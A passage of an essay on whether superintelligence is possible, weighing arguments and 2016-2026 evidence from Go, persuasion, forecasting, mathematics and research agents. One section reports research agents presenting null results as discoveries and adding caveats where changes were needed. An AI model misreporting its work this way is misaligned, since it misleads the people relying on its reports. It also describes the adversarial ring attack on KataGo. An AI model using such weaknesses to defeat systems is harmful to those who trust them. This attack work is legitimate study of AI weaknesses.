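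Extra memory could matter just as much, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Seven facts make 21 pairs, while a thousand make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. At ten seconds each, someone with good notes would need 58 days without a break to examine all the pairs and nearly 53 years to examine the groups of three. People instead use hunches to decide which facts might belong together, and sometimes miss a connection as a result. A mind that could hold all thousand facts at once could use hunches too and would miss fewer connections.

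Deutsch answers that people could have the same advantages, and he points out that writing already helps us think. But reading and writing are slow, and axons can't carry signals 10,000 times faster than they do now, so a person who wanted to think that fast would have to replace their neurons with something else. The result would be an artificial system that outperformed every unmodified human, which would make it an ASI that used to be a person. So if step 5 is true, there is plenty of room above the present human level, and Deutsch's argument is about whether people could keep up.

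### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, many of them better than us at something, but none better at everything. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which together beat people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

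Some minds can be ranked, though he is right that many can't. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, we can rank them without deciding how much each event should count. ASI is defined in a similar way, as far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so it doesn't require a single scale. The comparison with industrial machines is also weaker for software, because a crane can't turn into a scalpel, whereas the same computer can run a chess program and then a translation program.

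Kelly also asks why we assume that the limit of intelligence is far above us. He argues that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is probably finite too, and humans could already be at the maximum.

A finite limit on intelligence could still be far above the human level. The speed of light limits how fast anything can move, but it is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest human sprinters, who reach about 12 metres a second. Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines are already far beyond us in arithmetic and memory, so we are clearly not at the limit in those dimensions. He offers no reason to think that we are at the limit in all the others, except the lack of evidence that we aren't.

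### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel does offer a reason. In an essay first published in 2017, now in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that getting better at some problems always means getting worse at others. His inspiration is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the best option by trying one after another. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂,

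Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a score to each option, and the sum runs over every possible f. The number of different options tried is m, d is the list of scores found, and P is the probability of finding that list. So every method does equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who can open two boxes will find one prize on average over the eight arrangements, whatever method they use. Looking in one box before choosing the next doesn't help, because each unopened box still holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements.

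Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always match, which leaves four arrangements. Someone who opens box 1, then box 2 if there was a prize or box 3 if there wasn't, gets 1.25 prizes on average. Someone who reverses the second choice gets 0.75. The first method is now much better because the boxes follow a pattern.

The real world has patterns too. There are about 10^30 possible black-and-white pictures of ten dots by ten, and nearly all of them look like television static. The theorem gives each picture equal weight, but people almost never need to make sense of static. A commenter on Hoel's essay points out that if the theorem applied to the problems people face, humans would be no better at solving them than lizards.

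Hoel knows that the theorem covers all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood, so he relies on a broader principle. He asks the reader to imagine an organism fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but evolution could never produce it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, tells funny stories and factors huge numbers. He says even a fairly good generalist would lose to specialists.

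### Do humans have anything left to trade?

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, accepts that no mind can be the best at everything, but argues that human brains are so far from the ideal compromise that a machine could improve on them in many ways at once.

Brains use much of their capacity to cope with the limits of living cells rather than to solve problems. Natural selection also shaped them for life in groups, where being likeable can help more than being right. A machine could be built without these constraints, leaving more of its capacity for thinking.

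Trade-offs could also be temporary in a machine. If a sharper memory makes a person less creative, they can do little about it, but a program could switch between a setting that favours memory and one that favours creativity, depending on the task.

Human groups waste effort as well. Most of our great intellectual achievements needed many people, who each had to learn much of the same material and then explain their ideas to one another in vague language. A machine could combine its parts far more efficiently. Human civilization already comes fairly close to Hoel's impossible organism. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive disasters that would kill us, but we can clear them from a square kilometre if we want to, and they can't do the same to us.

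The essay's claim that mental abilities support one another is less convincing. Its evidence is that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but differences in health and schooling could produce that pattern even if the best possible brains faced severe trade-offs. Similarly, healthy people tend to be both stronger and faster than sick people, but a champion weightlifter can't win a marathon. The essay also acknowledges that nobody knows where the trade-offs for machines begin.

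Hoel's argument about specialists doesn't rule out ASI either, because an ASI only has to beat humans. It could lose to a chess program, as we do, and it could run that program when it needed to. Hoel later wrote in an added note that single systems now do well at many tasks without the kind of switching he had described, and that he expects human-level AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

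### A theoretical best mind

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by giving simpler tasks more weight. With unequal weights, some agents can be better than others on average, and Hutter's AIXI is the best of all. At each moment, AIXI gives every computable hypothesis μ about the world a weight

w(μ) ∝ 2^(−K(μ)) × P(observations so far | μ)

K is again the length of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis. Suppose AIXI has seen a light flash ten times out of ten, and that "it always flashes" takes 10 bits to describe while "it flashes at random, half the time" takes 8. The random hypothesis starts with four times as much weight because it is two bits shorter. But it gives ten flashes in a row a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so "it always flashes" ends up with 256 times as much weight. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term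 reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight. It explores only when it expects what it learns to bring more reward later.

No computer can do this, because no program can find K for every hypothesis. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that works, a computer would have to solve the halting problem by determining which shorter programs never finish. Programs can approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues explain that the simplest approximations need rapidly increasing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not computable itself.

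AIXI is therefore an upper bound on Legg and Hutter's scale. A specialized program could beat it on a particular test, but no agent can have a higher average score, or learn from fewer mistakes on average, with the same weights. Nothing in the mathematics puts a barrier at the human level. Nobody knows how people would score, though, and the scores depend on the programming language, so AIXI doesn't show how much room there is above us.

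### People with better tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

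Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI, because AI is a tool and people who use it become more capable as it improves. They concede that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But they think few important tasks are like chess. When a job such as controlling a nuclear reactor needs superhuman speed, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the rest.

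This is a good argument against assuming that AI would leave people powerless. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of ASI, because it compares ASI with people who are using AI. If a person and an AI together do no better than the AI alone, they match its intelligence only because they include it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing an ASI with people who have only the technology of 2010. The history of tools also suggests that there is room above the human level. If our ancestors had the same brains and could do so much less, the level humans have reached at any particular time is not a natural maximum.

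Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that does bear on premise 5. Some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no one can avoid because the outcome is partly random. No mind can predict the roll of a fair die correctly more than one time in six, for example. They believe trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections, and at persuading others to act against their own interests. These are testable predictions about what machines will achieve. If they are right, nothing will ever be far better than trained people at either task. But ASI would still be possible unless the same were true of a large share of intellectual work.

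### Problems that no mind can solve

Some limits apply to every mind. One is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program will eventually halt. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D, then runs forever if H predicts that D will halt and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

This rules out a method that works for every program, but leaves plenty of room for some minds to be better than others. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a program can give correct answers in many cases if it is allowed to answer "don't know" in the rest. Programmers already use tools like this, and a better mind would answer "don't know" less often.

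Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities has about 4.4 × 10^30 routes to choose from. A machine that checked 10^15 routes a second would need 140 million years to check them all. The writer Ramez Naam has used problems like this to argue that superintelligence would make less difference than people expect. Gwern sets out the argument roughly as follows:

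1. Most important tasks get much harder as they get bigger.
2. So even the best mind can solve problems only slightly bigger than the ones its rivals can solve.
3. Solving slightly bigger problems brings only slightly bigger rewards.
4. So being the best mind makes little difference.

Step 2 is somewhat persuasive. If each extra item doubles the time a problem takes, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

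Gwern replies that these limits mostly concern perfect answers to the hardest cases. In practice, mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes without checking each one. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they have found a route at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible one. Go is at least as hard as the salesman's problem in theory, but machines now play it far better than people. Sometimes people can change the problem instead of solving it. Warehouse owners can put barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people do.

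A commenter discussing *Complexity no bar to AI* on LessWrong objects that complexity is still a decent guide to how hard a task is, especially if it measures the typical difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That seems right, but two minds can differ greatly on a task even when both face the same mathematical limit. Sorting a million names by comparing two at a time takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. A computer can do that in about a second, while a person making one comparison a second would need seven months without sleep.

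Some of the limits are also unproven, since nobody has proved that the salesman's problem has no fast general method. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related and stronger conjecture about how slow general methods for such problems must be. These may turn out to be wrong, so they aren't yet a reason to expect the limits to disappear.

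### Chaos and waiting

Better measurements do surprisingly little to extend forecasts of a chaotic system such as the weather. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. The real gain would be smaller, because errors on small scales grow faster. An ASI could make better forecasts than people do, but not very much further ahead.

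Many discoveries also depend on experiments, and experiments take time. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it. Cells metabolize slowly, and a simulation can run faster than a real cell only by leaving something out. Kelly says that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

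Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. In a few hours, AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself at full speed. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast thinker who ran the same experiments would still need half as long. It would fail Genewein and colleagues' test of finishing in a tenth of the time. It could finish sooner by choosing more informative experiments and running several at once, so that it needed fewer rounds. Some experiments, such as a study of whether a drug helps people live longer, would still take years. An ASI might have to wait as long as anyone else for the result, and its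 advantage would be having chosen a better drug to test.

### Diminishing returns

Increasing intelligence could also become too difficult to be worth pursuing. Naam suggests that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern finds this hard to make sense of, because the AI could copy itself and produce one exactly as intelligent. He thinks Naam must mean that each improvement takes more computing than the last. That would slow progress, but someone with more computers could keep going.

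According to Gwern, animal intelligence shows diminishing returns from extra neurons. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Humans have 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but together they made humans intelligent enough to land on the Moon.

Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the rating of the leading chess program, Komodo, implied that it would score 94 percent of the points against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at his best. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This example favours Gwern's argument, because in a contest a small edge decides who gets the whole prize. A scientist who is slightly better than a rival may only make the same discovery slightly sooner.

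Gwern ends with a parable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, who argue about whether anything could be much more intelligent than a worm. The sceptical worm says that mazes get exponentially harder as they get bigger, that extra neurons would need too much food, and that worms can already compute anything a larger creature could. Each of these arguments has a counterpart in the case against ASI, and the worm's conclusion is wrong. Deutsch would answer that people can explain things and worms can't, so people who doubt ASI need not be making the same mistake. But he would still have to accept that a mind could explain things 10,000 times faster than people do.

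## Do machines stop improving at the human level?

Machines now do enough of the same work as people that their scores are evidence about whether human ability is near a ceiling. If the best people were already close to the highest performance a task allows, machine scores should rise to about the human level and then flatten, however much computing power developers added. Scores that keep rising well past those of the best people show that the task allows better performance than people have reached.

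The test works only if the task allows higher scores. A careful child and a calculator can both get 100 percent on a page of sums, so their scores don't show how much better the calculator is. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, is much harder but has the same limitation. Once a program solves every problem, its score can't rise further, whatever else the program could do. The problems also have known answers, so a perfect score can't show that a program has gone beyond what mathematicians already know.

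Games avoid this because players' ratings depend on whom they beat. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go players use, a player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player with a 400-point lead wins about 91 percent of the time. The scale has no maximum, so ratings can keep rising until someone plays perfectly.

A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret than continued improvement. A program that learns by imitating people might stop there because it has no better examples to imitate, even if much better performance is possible.

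### Learning Go without human games

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Its neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. At first its weights were random, so it played nonsense. It improved by playing against itself:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried.
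2. It chooses a move that the search favoured, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. After the game, it adjusts the network's weights to bring the move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the estimates of the winner closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which then finds better moves still.

The program therefore always had a slightly better player to learn from. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days.

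| Program | Elo rating | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee, rated 1,446 points lower, should win about one game in 4,000. These ratings show no sign of a ceiling near the level of the best human players.

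Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. The human examples helped at first but then limited how well it played. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

Superhuman Go programs still have weaknesses that their ratings don't measure. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program they had trained to beat KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played badly enough in general that human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo's developers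 trained it against such attacks, but researchers found new ones that worked.

KataGo is still far better than people at ordinary Go. But its rating mostly reflects games against opponents who play normally, and a person who lost to the same trick twice would start looking out for it.

### Two forecasts about human limits

Go is only one game, but researchers have since tested machines at forecasting and persuasion, the two fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be close to the limit. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Their prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own self-interest.

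Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the predictions were not fully precise, because they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human failings, such as running out of patience while trying to persuade someone.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

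The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
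|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different calculation. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, even the best individual was 4 points behind the AI.

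The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

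So the AI won by saying more, and there is no sign that it argued better word for word. That still counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness matters in only a few tasks. They might answer that a team of debaters writing at the same time could have kept up. Nobody tested that, and debaters couldn't use prepared text because the experimenters had disabled copying and pasting.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI increased the share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 6.6.

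None of this tests the forecast as worded, because changing an opinion requires no sacrifice and giving away part of a pound is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to an earlier experiment in which people could give up £20, pointing out that many people donate to charity voluntarily. Their prediction could still be right. But they based it on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit, which is hard to maintain for ordinary political opinions when an AI outdid world champions by so much.

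Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might do better face to face.

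### Forecasting

Forecasting has an unavoidable error, and a small calculation shows why it is hard to tell how close people are to it. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

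Suppose a party has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and have an expected penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent would have an expected penalty of 0.22. No forecaster can expect a penalty below 0.21, so even a large improvement in judgement looks small in the scores. Nobody knows the true probability for a real election, so the practical way to find the limit is to see where scores stop improving.

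Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a disagreement about whether AI can forecast much better than the best people. Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may be near the limit, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3 to 6 percent more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film revenues. The blog's author replies that the markets' gain in sports was half as large as the gain from knowing which two teams were playing. He adds that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues work hard to keep matches even. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

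On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his winning program. The contest covered politics, oil prices, restrictions on data centres and other topics, and nobody had to predict more than about four months ahead. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

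In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ran a test that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wording more closely, comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI programs on 99 questions. The AI team averaged 1.25 points below the humans, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above, so it isn't clear from the test which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20.03 points behind. In the 2026 test, the humans still did better on 64 percent of the questions, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual program.

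Other evidence points to rough equality. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. Telling the Future explains that parity here means their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Some earlier claims of parity were weaker because they relied on events that had already happened, and information about the outcome can leak into such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives one example in which a language model beat a human crowd, with an average penalty of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Without a statistical correction that the researchers applied only to the model, its penalty was 0.0999 and the crowd was ahead.

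People may also keep an advantage on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts thought AI was still worse than the best forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly. We would see scores near the human level whether AI was about to hit a limit or was on its way past that level. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If AI programs match teams of professionals and then stay at that level for years while improving at everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence for a ceiling.

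### Mathematics in 2026

Unsolved problems are a better test of a mathematician than questions with known answers, although a problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that it had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. In January 2026, however, GPT-5.2 and a program called Aristotle produced a new proof for one of the problems with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao has cautioned that the first problems AI solves tend to be the easier ones that few people had worked on.

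OpenAI made much bigger claims later in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It concludes that when an outside force pushes the fluid, the solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians in history, published about 1,500 papers in his life.

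Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the problem mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and outsiders have had little time to read them. Until they do, the claim that AI can prove many new theorems is safer than the claim that it is a far better mathematician than the best people. A mathematician's reputation also depends on choosing questions and inventing concepts that others find useful, and a proof checker can't assess either ability.

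### Research without a clear score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

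The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had good initial ideas, close to the authors' own, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, found nothing and presented that as a discovery. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their money unspent.

The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The models were apparently better at recognizing weak research than at improving it.

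Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had publicly predicted limits for AI, both worked on the study, though Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and the records they could release so that others could judge. A second attempt at one of the questions, with a different company's model and software, went wrong in much the same ways. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer ones might do better.

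Kirgis and colleagues list several other AI research projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measurement, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained. In those tasks, as in Go, an agent can try something, see at once whether the score improved and try again thousands of times. Forecasting is becoming more like this, because developers can have a program repeat the same forecast from a snapshot of old data as often as they like. People can't do this because they remember what happened. But nobody has an equally quick way to score whether a research question was worth asking.

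### From some fields to nearly all

An ASI has to be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Machines have surpassed people mostly in fields with fast, clear feedback, so the remaining fields will not necessarily follow at the same rate.

Being better than people at most parts of a job may also add little if a machine does one essential part badly. The research agents could write code and run experiments faster than any person, but their papers were unpublishable because the agents chose the wrong experiments.

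Even so, these results are evidence against the view that human ability marks a general limit. AlphaGo Zero passed the level of the best players within two days and kept improving. Persuasion is a different kind of task from Go, and the models that beat people at it were general-purpose ones that can also write software and discuss medicine. In open-ended research the agents fell well short of skilled people, which shows that present methods don't yet reach the human level there but can't show that progress stops at that level.

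Even if research judgement has a ceiling, most scientists must be well below it, because they differ a great deal in how often they choose fruitful problems. It would be hard to measure whether the best are near it. When organizers of a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers who disagree that often could easily fail to recognize a researcher whose judgement was better than their own.
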